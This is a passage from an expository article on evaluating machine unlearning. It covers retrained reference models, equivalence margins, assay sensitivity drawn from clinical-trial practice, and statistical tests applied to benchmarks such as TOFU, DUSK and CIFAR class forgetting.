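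The lower end stayed at −0.089, so on a literal reading the pooled result passes a non-inferiority test. Shihab and colleagues still concluded that they could not certify non-inferiority. Four of the six variants failed individually because their intervals were too wide, and two variants of the same configuration gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133. They estimate that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks, or 150 to 1,500. They took their 15 tasks from a benchmark section that has only 115.

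## Which model should serve as the reference?

The margin and sample size calculations assume that the evaluator has already chosen a reference. For data deletion, Yoon and colleagues want the reference to be a model retrained on the retain set with matching hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). Researchers who claim unlearning should say how they produced the reference and report how much the treated model differs from it on both the forget questions and general ability.

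Few benchmarks use a retrained model as the reference throughout. TOFU compares the treated model with a retrained one, but some later papers that use TOFU omit the retrained model. MUSE uses a retrained model to measure privacy leaks but scores memorisation by ROUGE-L alone, where lower is better. RWKU, which tests whether a model has forgotten facts about famous people, has no retrained reference.

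### Objections to a retrained reference

Developers often can't afford to retrain a frontier model, and they may no longer have the original training code or complete records of the data. Yoon and colleagues reply that these obstacles don't change what unlearning means. They say a developer who can't retrain should name the best available substitute, or claim only that the model doesn't disclose the data. That rule covers how the developer may describe the result, but an evaluator still needs to know how much evidence a comparison with a substitute provides.

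Others think it is enough if the model doesn't answer. Yoon and colleagues reply that a model may withhold information on one set of prompts and still reveal it when the request is reworded. Stopping the model from answering can also make it differ from the reference. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines how far a method can raise a model's error on the forget target while staying statistically close to retraining. Under its strict definition of closeness, the probabilities of any outcome after unlearning and after retraining can differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the tolerance. In the invented chemistry example, the reference answers 52% of the questions correctly. If a developer promises a factor of at most 1.5, the treated model's expected score can't fall below 52/1.5, or about 35%. A policy that requires a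 score of 25% would have to allow a factor of at least 2.08.

A retrained model may also hallucinate, making up plausible answers because it lacks the facts. Somebody who asked a company to delete their data might reasonably object if the model then invents things about them. Yoon and colleagues call this an expected consequence of removing information, and say the evaluator should check whether the treated model behaves as the reference does in the same conditions. This standard is consistent, but a treated model that says "I don't know" could fail an equivalence test against a reference that guesses, even though most users would prefer the honest answer. A developer who wants both closeness to the reference and honest abstention could test for closeness first, then add a rule about when to abstain and test that rule separately.

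Some researchers would keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues find this reasonable if each term has its own guarantee and baseline. For dangerous capabilities, the baseline might be a model trained on filtered data.

### A reference that still knows the facts

The retrained model may still answer questions about the forget set because the same information appears elsewhere in the training data. For example, a company might have to delete a newspaper's report of an earthquake while keeping a Wikipedia article about it. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK to test such cases. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12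 who appear nowhere else. The first document is the forget set, so a model retrained on the other four should be able to answer questions about the 60 shared professors but not about the 12 who appear only in the first. It should also be unable to reproduce the first document's wording, which DUSK measures separately.

Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and applied nine unlearning methods. The table gives ROUGE-L scores out of 100 for the original model, the reference and four of the treated models. Task arithmetic, in the last row, applies gradient ascent to the most strongly memorised examples and then subtracts the weight changes from training on the forget set.

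| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in a retained document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

All nine methods scored at least 19 points higher than the reference on the facts that should have been forgotten and at least 24 points lower on the shared facts. Part of the loss on shared facts comes from the stopping rule, since Jeung and colleagues ran each method until its score on the retained documents fell below 70. Stopping earlier would probably have preserved more of the shared facts, but also more of the facts to be forgotten.

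An evaluator without a reference could easily misread these results. Suppose the evaluator asked the same number of questions about each of the 72 professors in the deleted document. The original model would average about 96, the reference 83 and the gradient-ascent model 46. An evaluator who assumed that lower scores were better would rate gradient ascent a great success, even though most of the drop comes from facts that did not need to be removed.

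### One recipe gives many references

The DUSK reference scored 3.9 points below the original model on facts from the retained documents, although both models had trained on them. The gap may be noise, or it may be because both models made five passes over their data, so the reference, with only four documents, made fewer weight updates. Jeung and colleagues could have matched the number of updates instead of the number of passes, and either could count as using the same recipe. An evaluator should therefore fix the recipe before comparing any models, so that a developer can't train several references and report only the closest.

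The random seed also matters, though how much depends on the endpoint. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, retrained an image classifier five times after removing 10% of its training images. Accuracy on the removed images averaged 93.25%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points between runs. On a more sensitive measure, based on traces of training in the model's internal activity, the average was 87% and the standard deviation was about 10 points.

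### Training in a different order

Developers usually train chat models in several stages. They might first teach the model to follow instructions, then add specialist knowledge, mathematics and safety behaviour. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order of these stages affects what happens when the developer later tries to remove one of them. They study *local* methods, which use only gradients calculated on the forget set. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation are local methods.

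Their theorem concerns a linear model, which predicts by adding up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight. The model has more weights than it needs to fit its data, as large neural networks do. One copy learns dataset A and then dataset B, while another learns B and then A. In each stage, a penalty keeps the weights near their values from the stage before, so the two copies end up with different weights. Both then run gradient ascent on the same forget set. Each step depends on the model's current errors, and when one copy's update is subtracted from the other's, the correct answers cancel out. What remains is

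Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where Δₜ is the difference between the copies' weights after t steps, X holds the k forget examples, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. Any part of the initial difference that affects predictions on the forget examples grows by a constant factor or more at every step. If that part changes predictions by 0.01 and grows by 10% per step, it changes them by about 1.2 after 50 steps.

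Let dₜ be the average squared difference between the copies' predictions on m test examples. The theorem says that from some step onwards

dₜ ≥ (σ² ‖PΔ₀‖² / 4m) (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

Here PΔ₀ is the part of the initial difference that lies in the directions of the forget examples, σ measures how strongly such differences show up on the test examples, and ρ is an average growth rate. All three are positive, so the bound grows exponentially. If both copies were within a squared distance ε of the same reference, the squared distance between them would be at most 4ε. Once dₜ exceeds 4ε, at least one copy must be farther than a squared distance ε from the reference.

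If "the same recipe" includes the order of training, the two copies may have different references, and the theorem doesn't rule out that each is close to its own. The experiments largely avoid this problem. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages: instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics and safety. They kept the first three in a fixed order, placed the safety stage first, second, third or last, and then used local methods to unlearn it. Without the safety stage, all four versions of a model have the same recipe, so they share one reference.

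The table shows some results for gradient ascent. Forgetting is the drop in the average log probability of 21 ways of refusing, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Position of the safety stage | Forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B | Forgetting, Qwen2.5 14B | Change in GSM8K accuracy, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 0.1 | +5.9 points |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.4 | −7.5 points |
| Third | 8.2 | 2.7 | −22.5 points |
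| Last | 2.9 | −0.9 | +0.7 points |

The change in GSM8K accuracy differed by up to 28 points between orderings for this Qwen model, and by up to 24 points for a Llama model with 13 billion weights. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the safety stage came last. Yu and colleagues call this a recency effect. In the Qwen model, refusals even became slightly more likely on average.

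The order of training can also affect how thoroughly a model forgets. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter model two ways of agreeing to harmful requests and one way of refusing, in six orders, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the agreeing replies. In four orders, only that reply became unlikely. In the other two, where the model had learned the targeted reply first, both agreeing replies became unlikely.

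Yu and colleagues note that their proof covers only gradient ascent on linear models, and that their results don't apply to methods that use retained data, change the original training to prepare for deletion, or rely on certified procedures with more access to the data or model. Because the experiments produced 60 treated models, they could repeat runs with different seeds only on the smallest ones. In one of these, with 1.5 billion weights, the differences between seeds were small for the first few steps and then widened. The formula for Δₜ would predict this, because it applies to any initial difference in weights, whatever its cause.

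The experiments also compare treated models with each other, since Yu and colleagues did not train the shared reference. The GSM8K figures are changes from each model's own starting accuracy. If two versions of the Qwen model had started with the same accuracy, a 28-point difference between their changes would put at least one of them 14 points or more from the reference. If they started with different accuracies, that minimum distance could be larger or smaller.

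### Does a finite margin escape the theorem?

A margin doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem applies to every finite tolerance. With growth of 10% per step, making ε ten times larger delays the guaranteed failure by only about 12 steps. But developers stop after a limited number of steps, and the theorem doesn't cover the early ones. Accuracy also can't diverge without limit, since it stays between 0% and 100%. A particular treated model can therefore be within 5 points of its reference. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the same local procedure, run for long enough, will bring every model to a common reference regardless of its history. An evaluator should test each treated model rather than assume it passes because the method passed on another.

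Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: ignoring the training history, using only the forget set, and matching the retrained model. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that gives up only the second. The developer leaves a large model unchanged and trains only a final linear layer, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The layer's weights can be computed from two sums over the training examples. To delete an example, the developer subtracts its contribution from both sums and solves again. This gives the same layer as retraining it would, regardless of the order in which the examples arrived. But it works only if the forget set was not used to train the large model.

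Unlearning can fail even when it uses retained data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) studies methods that combine gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, using logistic regression, a simple classifier. Because the two sets are correlated, these methods can leave the model further from the retrained one than it was before treatment. Evaluators should therefore report the model's distance from the reference both before and after treatment.

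*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves a stricter limit, which applies even when the method takes no gradient steps. For example, a program might learn a cut-off for a blood test by storing the lowest reading from any sick patient. One hospital's two lowest readings are 3 and 4, and another's are 3 and 9, so the program stores 3 at both. If the patient with that reading withdraws, retraining gives a cut-off of 4 at the first hospital and 9 at the second. A method that has only the stored 3 and the withdrawn patient's record can't determine which is right. The choice with the smallest worst-case error is 6.5, which is off by 2.5 at either hospital.

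A margin of 2.5 or more would make the compromise acceptable in this example. But for a support vector machine, a classifier that draws the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, the right answers can be arbitrarily far apart, so no fixed margin is enough. Radić and colleagues also show that a program like the one in the example would have to retain on the order of m times as much information to support deleting up to m training examples. The original model and the forget set therefore don't always determine the reference, and evaluators also need the retained data or a reference that the developer trained while the data were still available.

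### Substitutes for full retraining

Several full retraining runs make the best reference. They support a claim that a treated model is within the margin of what retraining typically produces, and they show how much equally good references differ.

The next best option is to rerun only the part of training that used the data. If the forget set was used only in fine-tuning, the developer can return to the checkpoint, or saved copy, from just before that stage and continue without it. TOFU's references were made this way. If no earlier stage used the data, matching such a reference supports nearly the same claim as matching a fully retrained model, although the reference runs leave out seed noise from the earlier stages. Rerunning can be fairly quick. Yu and colleagues needed about a day on four H100 chips to put a model with 14 billion weights through all four stages, so five reference runs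 would take about five days. But rerunning only the last stage is not enough if an earlier stage used the data, because the model would still have learned from it.

Cai and colleagues used a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set as their baseline. This requires no further training if the developer kept the checkpoint, but the checkpoint lacks everything the model learned afterwards. In DUSK, the model before fine-tuning had no information about any of the invented professors, including the 60 shared ones, so a treated model that had lost all the shared facts would seem to match it well. An old checkpoint is therefore useful only for facts that appear nowhere outside the forget set.

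With smaller models, a developer can repeat the whole procedure many times and retrain a reference each time. This can show that a method works at that size and reveal serious faults before anyone uses it on a larger model. Results from small models are only weak evidence of whether a particular large model matches its reference. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with gradient ascent, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights forgot most when the safety stage came first. The 13-billion Llama and the 14-billion Qwen, which the team treated at a lower learning rate, forgot most when it came third.

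Tests that need no reference model provide the weakest support for equivalence. One such test, Zhang and colleagues' split-half dependence evaluation, looks for traces that training leaves in a model's internal activity. Examples that a model learns from together all shape the same weights, so its responses to them become statistically related. The evaluator splits part of the forget set into two random halves and measures the dependence between the model's responses to each half, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero for independent variables and rises with dependence. The evaluator shuffles one half 200 times to get a distribution of values, then repeats the procedure on two comparison sets, one that the model certainly trained on and one that it certainly did not. The model passes if the results for the forget set are more like those for the unseen set.

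Zhang and colleagues first checked the method on retrained image classifiers, where they knew which images each model had seen. On the CIFAR-10 image set, with 1,000 images per test and 10% of the data removed, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.95 for one network but only 0.66 for another. They then tested four unlearning methods on the first network. Unroll clearly failed, because only 3% of its forget subsets looked unseen, compared with 87% for the retrained models. Random labelling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget images, reached 84%.

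Random labelling looks worse when compared with the retrained models. Its accuracy on the forget images was 98.6%, against 93.25% for retraining. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, leaving out the images lowered it by at most 6.75 points, and preserving 90% of that effect would require a margin of 0.7 points or less. Random labelling differed from retraining by more than 5 points, although its internal activity looked almost as it should. The split-half test can therefore detect remaining traces of the forget set, but passing it doesn't show that a model behaves like a retrained one.

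The test also needs access to the model's internal activity and a saved sample of its training data. Zhang and colleagues warn that the test may not distinguish unlearning from general forgetting. A completely broken model might not pass, however, because the two comparison sets would look alike. In a network with random weights, the difference between the sets was not significant.

### Comparing each release with the last

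If a developer updates a model every few months and uses the last approved release as the reference, small changes can add up to a large difference from the original retrained reference. Suppose the first treated model matches that reference at 40% on the forget questions, and each update recovers 3 points of the lost knowledge. Every update is within a 5-point margin of the one before, but the fifth scores 55%, 15 points above the original reference. With 10,000 fresh questions per model for each comparison, an update would pass TOST about 88% of the time, and all five would pass about 54% of the time. The fifth would almost certainly fail a comparison with the original reference.

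*Bio-creep* occurs in drug research when a slightly worse treatment passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard that the next treatment is compared against. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* notes that patients who switch treatments make the two groups more alike. If 10% switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A reference model accidentally trained on part of the forget set would cause the same kind of error, because it would be too similar to the original model.

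Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to simulate how often a treatment that passed each trial would actually be worse than the standard. The median across trials was 56%. This depends on their assumption that 69% of the new treatments were worse to begin with, so it doesn't mean that 56% of the approved treatments were inferior. If 50% were worse to begin with, an average of 36% of the treatments that passed would be worse. Many trials had margins so wide that passing hardly changed the odds that a treatment was worse.

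Software is easier to update than a drug, so the problem can develop faster. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated updates to a diagnostic program with a 5-point margin on both sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each update lowered one by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Every update therefore improved one measure and kept the other within the margin of the last version, but eight in a row would lower both by 5 points. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, performance consistently deteriorated.

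Comparing every update with the first version would stop this decline. But in another simulation, where the program improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, this rule let it lose much of what it had gained. Feng and colleagues instead require each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They test against the oldest version first, move toward the newest, and stop at the first failure, so they don't need to correct for running several tests on one update. They also limit the errors that build up over many updates. In their simulations, these rules controlled the drift while still approving most of the useful updates.

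US law has a simpler rule for medical devices whose makers have an approved plan for future changes. A new device can qualify by being substantially equivalent to an existing one, but the existing device must be the version that regulators cleared before any of the planned changes (U.S. Code, 2022). *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends that margins for migraine drugs draw on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials.

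For small updates to a treated model, a developer could keep the original retrained reference for the forget questions and compare the updated model's general ability with that of every approved release. A new model trained from scratch on different data would need a new reference, because the old one would not share its training recipe. Feng and colleagues' guarantees also weaken when the data change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which is rarely true of patients over several years. As with the constancy assumption, AI evaluators can partly avoid this problem by keeping every approved release and testing them all together.

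## How can an evaluation show that it would have caught a failure?

A treated model can pass an equivalence test against a good reference only because the evaluation is faulty. Suppose an evaluator accidentally cuts off every reply after a few words, so that only 5% of replies reach an answer, and marks the rest wrong. The original model's score on the forget questions falls from 95% to 4.75%, and the retrained reference's score falls from 40% to 2%. With 2,000 questions per model, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.8 to 3.7 points, inside a 5-point margin. The untreated original model would therefore count as equivalent to a model that never saw the data.

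### Assay sensitivity

This evaluation lacks *assay sensitivity*, which *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the FDA's edition of an international guideline, defines as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Without it, two drugs can look alike because neither worked in the trial.

In a trial of a new antidepressant against an established one, for example, both groups may do equally well because the patients skipped their pills, would have recovered anyway, or never had depression. Such faults hide differences between the drugs, so a company trying to show that its drug is better has good reason to prevent them, while a company trying to show only that its drug is no worse benefits from them. Noisy measurements do work against the second company, because they widen the confidence interval and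 make non-inferiority harder to show. The dangerous faults are those that shrink the difference between treatments. Cutting off the replies does this and also narrows the interval, because scores near zero vary little.

A non-inferiority trial usually contains no direct evidence of its own assay sensitivity, meaning its ability to distinguish effective drugs from ineffective ones. The company running the trial has to argue that similar past trials regularly distinguished them, and that it ran the new trial equally well. This argument is weak for conditions such as depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, where drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo.

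### Testing a score on models with known histories

Dorna and colleagues' experiment on 60 models, half of them trained on TOFU's forget-set facts, is the closest thing unlearning has to a record of past trials. In pairs with one model from each half, the truth ratio correctly identified the model trained on those facts 95% of the time, compared with 79% for ROUGE and 71% for the probability of a paraphrased answer. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses the same check for models that handle both images and text.

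Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, extended the comparison to 20 scores. Their own Unlearning Depth Score did best, at 97%. To calculate it, the evaluator runs the original model on a forget question but replaces its internal activity at one layer with the treated model's. If the treated model has lost the information, the correct answer becomes less probable. The evaluator divides this drop by the drop caused by the retrained reference's activity, then takes a weighted average over the layers where the reference has an effect.

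The formula caps each layer's ratio at 1. If the reference's activity lowers the log probability by 2 and the treated model's lowers it by 1, the score for that layer is 0.5. A broken model whose scrambled activity lowered it by 6 would have a ratio of 3 before the cap, so it would get a perfect score of 1. The comparison of 60 models doesn't expose this weakness because its two groups differ in what the models know, and neither is meant to represent models that no longer work. A high success rate therefore shows that a score can detect remaining knowledge, but doesn't show whether it can detect damage.

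Lee and colleagues did correct a similar flaw elsewhere. Dorna and colleagues also checked whether scores stay stable when a developer stores a model's weights at lower precision, but their formula penalised only a rise in apparent knowledge. Lower precision can garble a model's writing and reduce its ROUGE score whatever the model knows, and the formula counted this as perfect stability. The new formula is

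stability = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

If ROUGE falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the old formula gives 1 and the new one gives 0.67.

### Adding the original model and a broken one

A drug company can get direct evidence of assay sensitivity from a *three-arm trial*, which compares the new drug, the established drug and a placebo in the same patient population at the same time. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a working drug, and the company can then interpret a close result between the new and established drugs.

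An unlearning evaluation can do the same by including the original model, which corresponds to the placebo. Doctors can't ethically give patients a placebo when an existing drug would prevent death or lasting harm, but an evaluator is free to test the original model. The developer already has it, so including it only requires one more run of the evaluation.

The original model's score must differ from the reference model's by more than the margin. To show this, the evaluator should require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie outside the margin. A statistically significant difference isn't enough. When the evaluator cut off the replies, the two models still differed by 2.75 points, or 4.8 standard errors, which is highly significant but smaller than the margin. With 2,000 complete replies per model, the interval runs from 53 to 57 points, well outside the margin.

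Including the original model shows that the evaluation can detect remaining knowledge. To show that it can also detect damage, the evaluator needs a fourth model, a deliberately degenerate one that must fail. Similarly, under the FDA guideline, a trial meant to show that a drug doesn't cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does. Otherwise, a trial that finds no side effect might have missed it in everyone.

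| Drug trial | Unlearning evaluation | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | Treated model | Equivalent to the reference |
| Established drug | Retrained reference | Basis for the comparison |
| Placebo | Original model | Clearly above the margin |
| Drug known to cause the side effect | Degenerate model | Clearly below the margin |

A model with random weights is a poor choice for the fourth row because almost any test of fluency would catch it, although using one would at least reverse TOFU's check, in which such a model was supposed to pass. A model that produces gibberish only on the forget topic is a harder test. The evaluator can also vary the amount of damage, for example by replacing some of the reference's replies with gibberish. Replacing a quarter of them lowers the reference's score from 40% to 30%. On 2,000 questions, the interval for the difference runs from −12.5 to −7.5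 points, so an evaluation with a 5-point margin should fail this model. Replacing one reply in eight would lower the score to 35%, exactly at the margin.

The evaluation must show that the degenerate model is outside the margin. An inconclusive result would not be evidence that the evaluation works, because a test with only ten questions could not establish equivalence for any model, however good.

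### Forgetting a class of pictures

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) studied SalUn, a method for making an image classifier forget a whole class, such as cats. SalUn trains the classifier to give random wrong labels to cat pictures and correct labels to everything else, changing only the half of the weights that a "saliency mask" selects as most relevant to the forgotten class. Their experiment included the original model, the retrained reference and an untrained network.

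Habbati and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights matters by comparing SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping the rest of the training the same. They used two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and made models forget ten classes from each, one at a time, with three seeds per class.

All three treatments reduced accuracy on the forgotten class, cats, to 0%. The retrained reference also scores 0% because it never learned the label, so an equivalence test on accuracy would show a perfect match. Running the same test on the original model would not reveal a problem, because that model identifies most of the cats correctly and would fail the test as it should. But a broken classifier that called everything a ship would also score 0% on cats, so accuracy on the forgotten class can't distinguish forgetting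 from damage.

Accuracy also doesn't measure what the models still represent internally. Habbati and colleagues therefore measured *prototype recovery*. They averaged the model's internal activity for five pictures of the forgotten class and used this average as a prototype. They then counted how many other pictures of the class were closer to it than to the prototypes of other classes.

| Model | Recovery on CIFAR-10 | Recovery on CIFAR-100 |
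|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained reference | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the treated models kept nearly all of the original's ability to group the forgotten pictures. The three treatments were equivalent to each other within 5 points by TOST, with p-values below 0.001. Habbati and colleagues fixed this margin in advance, but they based it on the variation between seeds, about 3 to 4 points, which is a poor justification. The margin is still defensible on CIFAR-10 because it is less than a tenth of the 52.8-point gap between the original and the reference. The choice of weights hardly mattered there, and none of the treatments came close to the retrained reference.

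The CIFAR-100 results show why an evaluation needs both the original model and an untrained network. The original scores 42 points above the reference on prototype recovery, so this endpoint can detect an untreated model. But the untrained network scores only 3 points below the reference, which is within the margin. A network that has learned nothing could therefore look much like a successfully treated one, so a match on this endpoint is weak evidence that the treatment worked.

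Habbati and colleagues used TOST only to compare the treatments with each other. They compared the treated models with the retrained reference using a difference test and found no significant difference on CIFAR-100. They rightly warn against reading this as evidence that the treatments work as well as retraining. But an equivalence test would not have prevented that mistake, because SalUn would have passed it. Applying TOST to their published per-class results gives a 90% interval of −4.7 to 4.9 points for the difference between SalUn and the reference, which is just inside the margin, with a p-value of about 0.048.

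Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, show that this pass would have been misleading. After SalUn, probes still identified 92.5% of the forgotten CIFAR-100 pictures, compared with 87.4% for the reference. The treatment had changed how the model represented the forgotten pictures without making them harder to separate from other classes. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) similarly compares a model's accuracy with what probes can recover from its internal activity.

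In another experiment, Habbati and colleagues froze the last part of the network and changed only the earlier layers. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, but prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 stayed at 59.0%. The probe found 92.2% of the pictures, nearly the same as with SalUn. A developer could therefore lower prototype recovery to the reference's level just by changing the later layers, even though the class would remain easy to find.

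On CIFAR-100, SalUn's probe result is only 5.1 points above the reference's, so a 5-point margin is almost as large as the whole difference between a treated and a retrained model. Finding the three treatments equivalent within that margin would mean little by itself. But they differed by at most 0.6 points on average, and the reported p-values imply that the true differences are probably below 2.5 points.

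Habbati and colleagues also trained the original models for 182 passes over the data but the retrained references for only 40. This difference may account for some of the 5-point gap on the probe, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 52-point gap in prototype recovery on CIFAR-10. They retrained only one reference for each class, so the results don't show how much equally good references would vary.

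On CIFAR-100, the comparisons between SalUn, the random mask and no mask were inconclusive for prototype recovery, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.20. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes instead of 10. The dataset has 100, so a larger test was possible, though each class would have required its own original and reference models.

### Testing whole collections of models

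The controls described so far must fail, but an evaluator can also include a second retrained model as a control that should pass. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) did this in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* and found that standard statistical tests rejected the second model.

Ribero and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used simplified versions of four unlearning methods to make them forget ten randomly chosen pictures. Fine-tuning continues training on the retained pictures. Pruning removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the ten pictures. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) weakens the weights that matter most for those pictures. The fourth method was random labelling, which SalUn also uses. They produced 5,000 models with each procedure and divided them into ten groups of 500 to run each test ten times.

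A *two-sample test* checks whether two collections come from the same distribution. Ribero and colleagues used several, including one based on the *hockey-stick divergence*, which allows a tolerance ε. For two distributions P and Q, it is

HS(P, Q) = max over S of [P(S) − e^ε Q(S)]

where S can be any set of outcomes. Suppose 30% of treated models and 20% of retrained ones fall in some region. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is 1.105, so this region gives a divergence of 30 − 1.105 × 20 = 7.9 percentage points. With ε = 0.5, the second term is 33 points, and the region no longer counts as a difference. The divergence is zero when no outcome is more than e^ε times as probable under P as under Q. The null hypothesis is that it is zero in both directions, and rejecting it means that unlearning has failed.

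Ribero and colleagues then propose a *three-sample test*, which uses the original, treated and retrained models. The evaluator tests whether the treated models are closer to the original models than to the retrained ones. They measure distance by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a function k that rates the similarity of two points:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

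Here x and x′ are separate draws from P, y and y′ are separate draws from Q, and E is the average. The distance is large when points resemble others from their own collection much more than they resemble points from the other one. With T for treated, R for retrained and O for original, the test statistic is

z = [MMD²(T, R) − MMD²(T, O)] / SE

At the 5% level, the test flags a failure if z is above 1.645. The table shows how often each test flagged a failure. The column for tests without a tolerance covers MMD, a variant called DrMMD, and the hockey-stick test with ε = 0, which all gave the same results.

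| Models compared with the reference | Two-sample tests without a tolerance | KALE, another two-sample test | Hockey-stick test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| SSD | 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labelling | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained for half as long | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained with larger batches | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

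Without a tolerance, three of the tests rejected every model, including those retrained from scratch without the ten pictures. These retrained models differed from the reference because Ribero and colleagues had halved the training time or doubled the number of pictures per training step. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), a less technical account for Google Research, calls this a false positive, since the retrained models can't contain anything learned from the deleted pictures. The tests correctly detected a difference between the distributions, but that difference has no bearing on privacy. The theorem by Yu and colleagues suggests that treated models may differ from retrained ones for similar reasons.

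The tolerance didn't solve the problem. With ε = 0.1, the hockey-stick test always rejected the models retrained for half as long, but it usually passed pruning and SSD, which the three-sample test always flagged.

KALE lacked assay sensitivity. It never detected a difference for four of the six procedures, although the other tests without a tolerance always did. An evaluator who used only KALE and treated a non-significant result as success would have passed pruning, SSD and random labelling every time. Ribero and colleagues suggest that the measure may work poorly on their ten-dimensional data.

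They also consider a broader null hypothesis, that the treated models match those produced by *some* way of retraining on the remaining data. Nobody has yet found a practical way to test it. The hypothesis would also need a minimum standard of performance, because "some way of retraining" could otherwise include stopping before the first step and leaving the network untrained.

### Being closer to the reference is not the same as being close

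The three-sample test passed both kinds of retrained models and flagged three of the four approximate methods, so it can detect some failures. But its null hypothesis is that unlearning worked, so a model passes when the evidence against this is too weak. As with any difference test, collecting less data makes a pass more likely. Ten runs also leave considerable uncertainty, since a procedure flagged in none of them could still have a true flag rate as high as 31%.

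In another experiment, Ribero and colleagues applied the hockey-stick test to six programs that should protect individual records by adding random noise but contain known errors. With 5,000 samples from each distribution, the test almost always caught three of the programs but caught each of the other three less than 18% of the time. It did much better than the earlier tool they compared it with, but an auditor still couldn't take a pass as evidence that a program was safe.

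The three-sample test has another problem that more data would not solve. A model can be far from both the original and the reference and still be slightly closer to the reference. In an example with a single score, the reference scores 40% on the forget questions and the original scores 95%. The table applies the three-sample rule to the distances between scores, assuming enough data to measure them accurately, and compares it with an equivalence test that has a 5-point margin.

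| Model | Score | Distance from the reference | Distance from the original | Three-sample rule | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 42% | 2 | 53 | Passes | Passes |
| Partly treated model | 60% | 20 | 35 | Passes | Fails |
| Model B, degenerate | 3% | 37 | 92 | Passes | Fails |
| Original model | 95% | 55 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

Any score below 67.5%, the midpoint between 40% and 95%, passes the three-sample rule. The rule thus requires the treatment to preserve more than half of the effect of leaving out the data, and it sets no lower limit on the score. When applied to a single score, it is another one-sided threshold, although the evaluator has used a retrained reference to set it.

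With more than one dimension, a broken model's result may depend on something unrelated to the treatment. Ribero and colleagues use a Gaussian function for k in their tests, which gives 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as points move apart. If the treated models are far from both other collections, the terms that compare them with those collections almost vanish. The numerator of z is then approximately

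E[k(r, r′)] − E[k(o, o′)]

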